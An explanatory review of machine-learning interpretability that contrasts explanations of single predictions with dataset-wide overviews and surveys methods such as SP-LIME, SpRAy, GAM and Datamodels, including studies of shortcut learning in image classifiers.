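# From explaining single predictions to surveying what a model has learned from its data

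## What explaining one prediction at a time leaves out

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of this work examines one case at a time. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan application, a researcher may want to know which facts about the applicant weighed most in that decision. Other work starts from a whole dataset, with thousands or millions of inputs, and summarizes how a model handles them in a map, a set of groups or a list of short descriptions that a person can look over in a few minutes.

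### Models, activations and explanations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". Most large models are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the new list is called the layer's *activation* for that input.

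An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a whole input, such as a sentence or a photograph, so that similar inputs get similar lists. These lists are often hundreds of numbers long, which is too many to plot directly. A *projection* reduces each list to two coordinates, usually with the t-SNE or UMAP algorithm, so that each input becomes a dot on a flat map. Two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances between the original lists, so some distances on the map will be misleading.

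An *attribution* scores how much each part of an input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to an output. The parts of an input, such as pixels, words or table columns, are its *input features*. A *learned feature* is a pattern the network learned to detect during training, such as fur or a plural noun.

A *local explanation* accounts for one output on one input. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the original near that input. SHAP splits a prediction into positive and negative contributions, one per input feature. It calculates each contribution by averaging how much the output changes when that feature's value is added to each possible combination of the others. A heatmap colours each pixel or word by how much of the output is attributed to it. *Individual Explanations in Machine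 Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) classes all three as local methods.

A *global explanation* accounts for how a model behaves over a whole dataset or a large part of it. House prices make the difference concrete. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, worked with generalized additive models, which compute a prediction as a sum:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

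Here x₁ to x_M are the features of a house, β₀ is the average prediction, and each f is a curve that the model learned for one feature. The curve for build quality is a global explanation because a rating of 9 adds about $50,000 to the predicted price of any house. The list of terms for one house is a local explanation. Two houses in the data had almost the same predicted price, $190,606 and $188,620. A quality rating of 8 added $22,295 to the first, while a rating of 6 took $14,340 off the second, and other terms offset most of that difference.

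In an additive model, local and global explanations come from the same curves, but a deep neural network can't be split into a sum in this way. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, says that people have usually settled for local explanation because a global one has to relate all of the model's predictions to each other. But the survey adds that global explanation helps reveal a general bias, or a habit of relying on some artifact in the pictures instead of the object.

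### Three senses of a learned data distribution

"The data distribution a model has learned" can mean any of three things. The first is the training data, described by the kinds of text or photograph it contains and their proportions. The second is the internal arrangement of inputs, or which ones the network gives similar activations. The third is the spread of outputs, which is what a text or image generator produces over many runs, or how often a classifier gives each answer across a dataset.

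Two models can learn different patterns from the same data. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) compared two models that used the same census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. About 90% of the records they loaded showed capital gains of zero. A linear model had learned a steady relation between capital gains and income. A neural network had learned an odder one, in which small gains pointed to a low income, large gains to a high one, and zero gains to neither in particular. A chart of the records alone could not have shown this difference. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a network may also encode a property in its activations without using it in its predictions.

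Tools differ in what they survey. A chart of column values surveys the data. Activation atlases (maps of an image classifier's activations) and sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features) survey the model's internal arrangement. A gallery of generated pictures surveys outputs. The people who do this work move among all three. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) lists what such people at Google may have to examine, including scraped web text, fine-tuning examples, benchmark questions, model outputs and logs of users' conversations with chatbots.

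### The arithmetic of reading and sampling

The ImageNet training set, on which researchers have trained many classifiers, contains roughly 1.2 million images. Someone who spent ten seconds on the heatmap for each image would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of forty-hour weeks.

Ten seconds is also optimistic. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) asked 16 people with machine-learning experience to look for faults in a model's written explanations of its answers about images. Participants opened about six examples each in ten minutes, or one every 100 seconds, though this includes time spent choosing examples and thinking aloud. At that pace, the 1.2 million images would take over 30,000 hours.

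The obvious remedy is to read a random sample. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of the inputs, a random sample of n inputs contains no case of it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 100 inputs will miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 input in 20 less than 1% of the time. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 input in 1,000, the chance of missing it rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, even though the full set contains some 1,200 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, a reader needs a sample of about 3,000, which takes more than eight hours to read at ten seconds per input. Because a single odd case among 3,000 rarely looks like a pattern, the reader may need to see several. A 95% chance of seeing at least five requires about 9,150 inputs and 25 hours.

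Averaging is another way out. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes how common software packages turn SHAP scores into what it calls "makeshift" global attributions: they take the absolute value of every score, average over the training data, and rank the features by the result. If φᵢⱼ is the score of feature j for input i, then

importance of feature j = (1/n) × (|φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|)

The ranking stays short however much data goes in, but it gives little weight to rare cases. A feature that contributes 50 points to one prediction in 1,000 and nothing to the rest has an importance of 0.05, below a feature that contributes 0.1 points every time. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it also cannot distinguish a feature that always raises the output from one that always lowers it.

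A *skimmable overview* is a summary that takes about the same time to read however large the dataset is, and that lets the reader open the underlying examples. Every input should count somewhere in the summary, so that a rare group has some chance of showing up. Each dot, group or phrase should also lead back to the inputs behind it, so that the reader can check whether the summary is right. A ranking of averaged scores covers the whole dataset but gives the reader no way to open the examples behind it. A spreadsheet lets the reader open every row, but few people get past the first screens.

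When reading time is fixed, any overview has to leave out detail. If an overview sorts the 1.2 million images into 100 groups, the average group holds 12,000, and a behaviour with 1,200 cases could go unnoticed inside one of them. This is a reason to build overviews from local explanations as well as raw inputs, since the model may label similar-looking images for different reasons. Carrillo and colleagues outline this approach, moving from individual cases to clusters of cases, then to parts of the model, and finally to the whole model. SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps, goes from single cases to groups.

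### Facets and the What-If Tool

*Facets* (Wexler, 2017) describes two displays in an early dataset-level tool that Google released in July 2017. One of them, Facets Overview, draws a small chart of the values of each input feature, can show a training set beside a test set, and puts the charts with the largest discrepancies at the top. On a set of census records, it revealed that the training labels were written "<=50K" and the test labels "<=50K.", with an extra full stop, so any score computed from the two would have been wrong.

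Facets Dive shows every input as a dot or a thumbnail, which the user can sort and colour by any feature. Wexler's team used it to arrange CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, in a grid with the human labels along one side and a classifier's predictions along the other. One picture in the cell for images labelled as cats but classified as frogs did show a frog, so the human label was wrong. Nobody would have found that picture from an accuracy figure, and few would have had the patience to find it by paging through the collection.

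Two years later, Wexler and colleagues presented the What-If Tool, which combined Facets Dive with a live model and let users ask both local and global questions. A user could change one value in a record and see how the prediction changed, find the most similar record with a different prediction, or compare error rates across groups defined by both sex and race. The tool also plotted how a prediction changed as one feature varied, for a single record or averaged over all records.

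One researcher used it on a model already in production, with a random sample of 2,000 test cases. The plot for one feature was flat on every record the researcher opened, because a bug had kept that feature from reaching the deployed model. The bug had gone unnoticed for some time. Examining a few single predictions revealed a problem with the whole model because the fault affected every record. The same procedure would probably have missed a fault in 1 record in 1,000. The tool was also limited in how much data it could handle. On an ordinary laptop it could hold about 100,000 rows of a table or about 2,000 small images, which is one six-hundredth of the 1.2 million above.

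### What practitioners asked for

Hohman and colleagues built Gamut, an interactive program for exploring additive models, mainly as a way to watch professionals at work. They first interviewed nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners about the questions a person should be able to put to a model, and boiled the answers down to six capabilities:

- explain one prediction
- compare the reasons behind several predictions
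- show what would change a prediction
- find similar cases
- locate the regions where the model is unreliable
- rank the features by their overall influence

Only the last two concern the model as a whole.

Hohman and colleagues then invited 200 data scientists at a large technology company, heard back from 33 and chose 12. Each spent an hour and a half with Gamut, thinking aloud while exploring two models. All 12 used both global and local explanations, and often moved between them. Novices tended to prefer explanations of single cases, more experienced participants preferred the curves for the whole model, and the most expert switched easily between the two. One participant noticed that many tiny contributions to a single prediction added up to a sizeable part of the total, so looking only at the top few features, as people usually do, left too much out. Several wanted to compare whole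 groups of cases, but Gamut allowed only two cases at a time. Participants were also quick to find reasons for an explanation without first asking whether it was correct.

The study is good evidence that the two kinds of explanation complement each other, but weak evidence about scale, because the participants worked with models chosen for their simple structure and small datasets. The largest described 1,599 wines, which one person could read through in an afternoon at ten seconds each.

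Later interviews came closer to everyday practice. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, spoke with 18 practitioners at a large technology company who worked with text. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical troubles with interpretability methods: framing the problem, investigating it with colleagues, and coping with the lack of standard practice across teams. A follow-up with seven practitioners tested early design ideas and suggested that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching on the job. These findings suggest that a better display alone would not have changed much, though the practitioners were not asking for overviews as such either.

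Qian and colleagues found the same gap between available tools and actual habits when they interviewed ten people at Google, which had released Facets seven years earlier. All ten checked their data by scanning it in a spreadsheet. "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle," one said. Those examples aren't a random sample, so the odds worked out above overstate how well this practice works. Seven also wrote their own analysis code. The participants liked spreadsheets because they are quick, familiar and easy to share with directors and lawyers, but admitted that looking at whatever they please invites confirmation bias. When asked about a better tool, six said it would have to summarize a dataset's salient features and identify the matching slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property. One toolmaker reported that users with 10,000 rows no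 longer wanted to review them row by row.

The complaint had hardly changed by 2026. Before designing ExCritique, Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and practitioners. One said of current practice, "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory." Another wanted to see the distribution of results first and then examples drawn from it, which is roughly what a skimmable overview provides.

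ExCritique follows that order. It shows the distribution of three quality scores over all of a model's explanations, a map of the dataset, and the full record for any dot on the map. The map is a useful reminder of the three senses above. A separate text-embedding model positions the dots, so the map shows how that model groups the contents of the images but doesn't show how the model under study arranges them.

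The 16 participants in the test tried ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style alternative for ten minutes each. They flagged an average of 2.44 potential problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference is modest and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but it is consistent with the interviews. Participants opened about as many examples in both tools, so the gain seems to come from choosing better ones. Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, and participants rated the spreadsheet slightly easier to use.

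### Whether the field has shifted

A count of the literature does not show a move away from single predictions and towards whole datasets. Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers on interpreting models that process language. They used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones by title and abstract, then to classify the remaining 2,009. One of the two authors checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

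In language-processing research, 57.3% of the papers dealt with local explanations and 42.7% with global ones. In other fields, the local share was higher overall, at 61.7%, but it depended heavily on who needed the explanation. It was 66.5% in healthcare, where doctors treat particular patients, and 25% in neuroscience.

Those percentages pool ten years of papers, so they cannot show whether the shares changed over time. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of attribution papers in language processing fell from about 45% to about 30%, while the share of papers in which a model explains its own answer in words rose from about 10% to about 25%. Both methods are local, and their combined share was about 55% in both years, so one way of explaining single predictions had partly replaced another.

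There is some evidence on the other side. Calderon and Reichart class mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal components, as global, and in 2023 and 2024 it accounted for 15.2% of the language-processing papers that used large language models and 10.6% of those that did not. But their global category is broad enough to include test suites and studies of internal components, which may give a reader no view of a dataset. Clustering a model's internal representations, the method in their scheme closest to an overview, accounted for only 0.5% of the papers that used large language models. Their count also stops in 2024 and leaves out image models, for which researchers built several of the best-known maps.

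Research on local explanation has continued since then. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. Its attribution graphs trace how learned features inside a language model combine to produce the output on a single prompt. For a prompt that begins "The keys on the cabinet", a graph can include a feature that responds to plural subjects. Open-source tools for drawing the graphs followed within about three months, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025), an interview with the paper's lead author. In May 2026 Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Yogesh quotes the announcement in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* and objects that the translator is itself a black box. Each graph describes one prompt and each translation describes particular activations,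 so anyone who produces a million of them still needs a way to read them.

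## Grouping explanations of single predictions

The most direct way to deal with a million local explanations is to compute them all, then have an algorithm either pick out a few for a person to read or sort all of them into groups. Researchers have done both since 2016, mostly with attributions, which are lists of scores and therefore easy to compare.

### SP-LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and a way to choose which of its explanations to read. They argued that accuracy on held-out data often overstates how well a model will do in use, so a person should look at some explained examples before trusting it. Because few people will look at many, their method, SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick"), selects B inputs, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

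It starts by running LIME on all n inputs. For a text classifier, LIME's altered copies are versions of the document that lack some of its words. Copies closer to the original count for more, and the simpler model is a linear one that uses at most K words. The results go into a matrix W with one row per document and one column per word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, or zero if the explanation does not use that word. Each word then gets an importance:

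Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The square root reduces the effect of frequency, so a word that matters in 100 documents gets only ten times the importance of a word that matters in one, if both matter equally in each document where they count.

The coverage of a set of documents is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over every word j for which Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some document i in V

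Coverage counts each word only once, so a second document explained by the same words adds nothing. Finding the set of B documents with the highest coverage is NP-hard, which makes an exact search impractical on large datasets. SP-LIME adds one document at a time, choosing the one that raises coverage most. The gain from adding a given document never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. For objectives of this kind, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

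Suppose that a classifier sorts emails into "atheism" and "Christianity", that LIME has explained its predictions for four of them, and that B is 2. The weights below are invented and are given in percentage points.

| | posting | host | re | church | faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 40 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Email B | 35 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email C | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Email D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
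| Column sum | 100 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Importance | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Individually, emails A, B, C and D cover 19, 16, 15 and 9 points of importance. The algorithm picks A first. B would then add nothing, C would add 5 for "church", and D would add 9 for "church" and "faith", so the algorithm picks D second, for a total of 28. Picking the two emails with the highest individual scores would have selected A and B, and the reader would not have seen a religious word.

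Rare features are more likely to be shown here than in a ranking of averages. Once the first picks have covered the common words, only new words raise the total, so an explanation built on an unusual word can be picked next. However, the picks don't show how common each word is. A reader who saw only A and D couldn't tell that "posting" appears in three of the four explanations.

The invented emails are based on a real case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on posts about atheism and Christianity from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to online discussion groups. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, largely by using header words and the names of prolific posters. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers then removed many such words by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored only 88.6%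 on the held-out posts. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier scored 69.0% and the first 57.3%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one.

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew the basics of religion but not of machine learning, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each participant saw six documents with six highlighted words per explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler baseline that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the documents were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People did well in all four, but clearly better with submodular pick than with random documents, and better with LIME than with the baseline.

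This fault was common. If the displayed documents resembled the training data, a random set of six would include the word "Posting" about 77% of the time, which helps explain why random selection also worked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare faults.

In a follow-up, participants marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each round had new participants, who took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on the web pages. Across all three rounds, participants removed an average of 200 words from each classifier when submodular pick chose the documents, compared with 157 when the documents were chosen at random. Submodular pick also led to better classifiers.

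SP-LIME has two drawbacks for large image collections. First, LIME is slow. It needed about ten minutes to explain a single prediction by Inception, a large image classifier of the time, so the 1.2 million ImageNet training images would have taken about 23 years on one machine. Second, the columns of the matrix have to mean the same thing in every row. A column can represent the word "church" in every email, but not the seventh patch of every photograph, because those patches are unrelated. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left this to future work.

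### SpRAy

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) got around the second problem by comparing where in the picture the attribution falls. Clever Hans was a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the people around him for cues. The researchers use his name for models that get the right answer from an accidental cue in the data.

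Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the pixels, their scores add up to the original output. This takes only one pass forwards and one backwards through the model. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) then has four steps:

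1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid. The main experiments used 20 × 20 cells, each holding the sum of the scores inside it, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, which turns the collection into a network, and apply spectral clustering. If W is a table with a 1 for every linked pair and D is a diagonal table with each heatmap's number of links, the algorithm computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, a set of numbers that describe how well connected the network is.
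4. Put the eigenvalues in order of size and look for a sudden jump, the *eigengap*. A network in m completely separate pieces has exactly m eigenvalues of zero. Real groups are usually loosely joined, so the first m eigenvalues are merely close to zero, and the jump after them suggests how many groups there are.

A person then looks at the groups and decides what each one has in common. The researchers also drew the heatmaps as a t-SNE map, but only to illustrate the result. (The actual analysis used a normalized version of L, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

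The eigengap is clear only when the groups are clearly separated. In an artificial example with four overlapping bell curves, the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero when the curves were narrow. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue was still visible when the curves were twice as wide, but disappeared when their width doubled again.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes fixed statistics over small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two had similar average precision on horses (a score that reflects both missed horses and false alarms), at 81.6% and 80.5%.

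The heatmaps of the Fisher vector model fell into four groups, which correspond to four ways of recognizing a horse:

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag, meaning a line of copyright text, in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the same tag in wide photographs

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag because they came from the same online collection. Erasing the tag stopped the model from recognizing the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the model classify the picture as a horse. By contrast, removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

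Clustering the photographs themselves in the same way gave one connected mass, as did clustering the neural network's heatmaps. The tag takes up too few pixels to make two photographs look alike, but it dominates the heatmaps of a model that relies on it.

Still, the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so finding it again with SpRAy was more of a check on the method. The class "aeroplane" is better evidence. Someone had already looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes and seen nothing wrong with this one, but its eigenvalues had unusually large gaps, and a small group of its heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures to a square by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in the sky, this produced smooth bands of blue, which the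 network had learned to use as evidence for the class.

To check this, they filled the bands in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it least. Pictures without planes also scored higher for "aeroplane" with a plain, sky-coloured border than with a busy one. This confirms that the network used the border, though by the researchers' measurements most of its evidence for planes still came from the planes. The border's smaller role is perhaps why a person paging through heatmaps had missed what SpRAy found.

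### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

A person can compare eigenvalues by eye for 20 classes, but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues automated that step in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). For each class, they clustered the heatmaps in several ways and measured the distance between cluster centres relative to the spread within clusters. They averaged this measure into a single score per class, τ, so that a person can start with the classes that have the highest τ.

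The researchers first tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are normally white on black. In each version, they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit, and they trained a network on each version. Then they coloured every test digit. Networks that had learned the colour as a shortcut would mistake other digits for the coloured one.

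The heatmaps split clearly for six digits (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9). For five of these, accuracy fell from at least 98% on ordinary digits to below 30% on the coloured test set. The exception was 1, whose network was not very confused. The digit 8 was more worrying, because its network often mistook coloured digits for an 8 but its τ score was close to zero, so an analyst relying on τ would have missed the problem.

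The results on ImageNet were similar. Anders and colleagues inspected by hand the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and noted which seemed to contain an artefact. The score was a good guide among the top 20 but little better than chance in the other two sets, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts too. This is a rough test because it relies on the researchers' own judgement, but it suggests that classes with high scores are worth inspecting and that those with low scores may still contain artefacts.

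The artefacts are easy to recognize once someone has pointed them out. The "laptop" class contained a large cluster of nearly identical pictures of a laptop lid, rendered from the same angle on a white background. Some of the "garbage truck" photographs shared a watermark, many of the "stole" photographs showed the garment on a mannequin, and "carton" had images with two watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters.

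Anders and colleagues also compared the problem with an easier one, detecting backdoors. A *backdoor* is a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data, such as a small grey patch on pictures of many different things, all labelled "airplane". An existing method that looks for outliers among a network's activations detected these pictures perfectly. When the researchers put the same patch only on real aeroplanes, as happens with natural artefacts, the method did no better than guessing. The activations for a patched aeroplane resemble those for other aeroplanes, so they are not outliers.

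### The reproducibility study of 2026

In these studies, the analysts either knew what they were looking for or could accept whatever they found. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy for a more demanding task. They tested whether its clusters could supply labels showing whether each training image contains a shortcut. Many methods for correcting a model's reliance on a shortcut require such labels, which rarely exist, and the two researchers knew of no broadly suitable way to get them other than SpRAy and labelling by hand.

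The experiments used five image datasets in nine versions. In Squares, the model has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. Smiling and Blond both consist of photographs of celebrities. The shortcut is the darkness of an added watermark in Smiling and the person's gender in Blond. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In Follicles, the task is to tell how mature an ovarian follicle is, and its size is a natural shortcut.

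Every dataset except Follicles had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut agreed with the correct class in 98% of each class's images. In the "asymmetric" versions, the shortcut's two values were equally common in one class, while one value appeared in 98% of the other class's images. In both versions, each rare combination of class and shortcut value had eight training images.

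The table gives accuracy in per cent. The test figures average over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50 in the symmetric versions. The fourth column shows the best result among four correction methods that received the true labels.

| Dataset | Validation accuracy, uncorrected | Test, uncorrected | Test, best with true labels | Test, CFKD | Usable SpRAy groups |
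|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5 | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 | yes |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0 | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 | yes |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0 | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 | no |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5 | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 | yes |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 | no |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 | no |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 | no |
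| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 | yes |
| Follicles | 89.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | yes |

The gap between the second and third columns shows that ordinary validation can greatly overestimate a model's accuracy. The uncorrected model for symmetric Camelyon17 classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but little more than half of the images in a balanced test set.

In four of the nine versions, Delzer and Bender could not get clusters that separated the images with the shortcut from those without it, either automatically or by hand. For some of the other five, they succeeded only after a long search through settings, such as the layer the attributions came from and the clustering algorithm. They could recognize a good setting because they knew the shortcut, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters. SpRAy is meant for cases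 where the shortcut is not known in advance.

The test was deliberately hard. The source tag appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, always near the bottom edge, while the rare group in this test made up 2% of its class. Gender also has no fixed location in a photograph, and Delzer and Bender blame this kind of complexity for the poor clusters on Blond. SpRAy seems to work when a shortcut is small, fixed in place and fairly common, and there is much less reason to rely on it otherwise.

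CFKD, which did best in six of the nine versions, needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data. Using it as a stand-in for a human expert is a generous assumption. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD.

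### GAM

For tables of data, the columns do mean the same thing in every row, so no grid is necessary. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, wanted to add what SP-LIME leaves out, the share of the inputs that each explanation stands for. Their method, GAM (global attribution mapping), first takes the absolute value of every attribution and divides by the total, so that each explanation becomes a list of percentages. It then compares two explanations by how differently they rank the features. One of their two distance measures is a weighted form of Kendall's tau:

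distance = sum of wᵢ × wⱼ over every pair of features i and j that the two explanations rank in opposite orders

where wᵢ is feature i's share in one explanation times its share in the other. Disagreement about the top features therefore costs far more than disagreement about minor ones. Take an explanation that gives income 60%, debt 30% and age 10%. Another that swaps income and debt is at a distance of 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. One that swaps debt and age is at a distance of 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, which is 36 times closer.

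GAM groups the explanations with K-medoids, an algorithm that represents each group by its most central member. It starts with K random explanations as centres, assigns every other explanation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the member with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The user reads K real explanations, each shown with the size of its group, and can open the cases behind them. A larger K divides the explanations more finely. Unlike slices with high error rates, these groups contain predictions that share a reason, whether or not the predictions were right.

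One test of GAM used artificial data with two features, A and B, where only A mattered for some cases and only B for the others. With an even split, GAM divided 2,000 cases into groups of 953 and 1,047. The central explanation for one group gave 93% of the weight to A, and the central explanation for the other gave 95% to B. When A decided 75% of the cases, GAM's estimate was 72%.

The groups were less distinct on real data. Ibrahim and colleagues grouped explanations for 1,000 mushrooms that a network had classified as poisonous or not. They found three groups, but about eight of the top ten features were the same in all of them. The colour of the spore print mattered most for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest.

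Because GAM uses absolute values, it may well put two applicants in the same group when a bank's model rejects one for a low income and accepts the other for a high one. GAM also compares every explanation with every other, which would mean about 720 billion comparisons for 1.2 million inputs. SpRAy makes far fewer comparisons because it analyzes one class at a time.

### Datamodels

An explanation can also point to training examples instead of parts of the input. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked how the prediction for one particular photograph would change if the model had trained on different data. Their answer is a weighted sum:

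predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d

Here d is the number of training examples, and sⱼ is 1 if example j was in the training set and 0 otherwise. The margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, so the prediction is right when the margin is positive. If four nearly identical photographs of a cat each have a weight of 0.3, removing all four from the training set should lower the margin by 1.2. Each photograph under study has its own list of weights.

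Ilyas and colleagues estimated the weights by training a great many models from scratch, each on a random half of the training set, and recording each model's margin for every photograph. They then fitted the weights by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant examples to zero. They could use the same models for all the photographs because each model can classify every one of them.

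The pool of trained models has to be huge. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the researchers trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the images. Each model took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so training them all would take more than a week on a machine with eight. Including other subset sizes and a second dataset, of satellite images, they trained about four million models. These were small networks trained on small images, and nobody could train a large language model that many times.

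The sums predicted the results for new random subsets very accurately, with a correlation of more than 0.99 between predicted and actual results. The weights also showed which training images a prediction depended on. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the training set) or mislabelling 35 was enough to make models get the test image wrong.

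Clustering the lists of weights can also give an overview, by grouping photographs whose predictions depend on the same training images. Each weight belongs to one training image, which a reader can open, while a single number in an ordinary embedding is usually impossible to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues used the clusters to find subpopulations that affect the model's predictions, and could then test a cluster by removing its images and retraining. The largest weights also revealed test images with near-copies in the training set, which inflate benchmark scores.

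A datamodel describes a training procedure rather than a single model, because two networks trained on the same data with different random starting points can behave differently. The datamodel's weights are therefore indirect evidence about a fault in a particular deployed model.

Later methods avoid most of the retraining. TRAK, which several of the same researchers published in 2023, trains far fewer models and estimates the weights from gradients, which measure how a small change in a model's internal numbers would affect its output on each example. This makes the approach practical for larger models, but the estimates rely on an approximation instead of the results of thousands of training runs.

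### Faults that pass from the explanations to the summary

Grouping explanations does not correct errors in them. If LIME or LRP explains 10,000 predictions wrongly in the same way, the explanations will form a large and convincing cluster.

LIME can be accurate in simple cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers that they had limited to ten words per document, so that they knew which words counted, and it recovered more than 90% of them. But they also described behaviour that LIME cannot express. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch of the picture is responsible, and an explanation made of patches will miss the reason. SP-LIME chooses from these explanations, so even a varied selection would miss the reason too.

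The choice of attribution method can determine what an overview contains. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which good players dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. As training went on, LRP heatmaps gave more and more weight to the tunnel. Gradient-based heatmaps for the same networks gave it none, so clustering them would not have revealed the strategy. The effect was milder for the mushrooms. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched from DeepLIFT to Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, they again got three groups, but the group sizes and the order of features changed. The order also shifted slightly with the choice of baseline, the neutral input that both methods compare each case with.

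Someone could even make an overview misleading on purpose. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a model to produce whatever heatmaps they chose without changing its predictions.

The best-supported findings here are therefore the ones tested by changing the input, as with the source tag, the padding and the coloured digits. A cluster only suggests what the model might be responding to, and these experiments showed whether it did.

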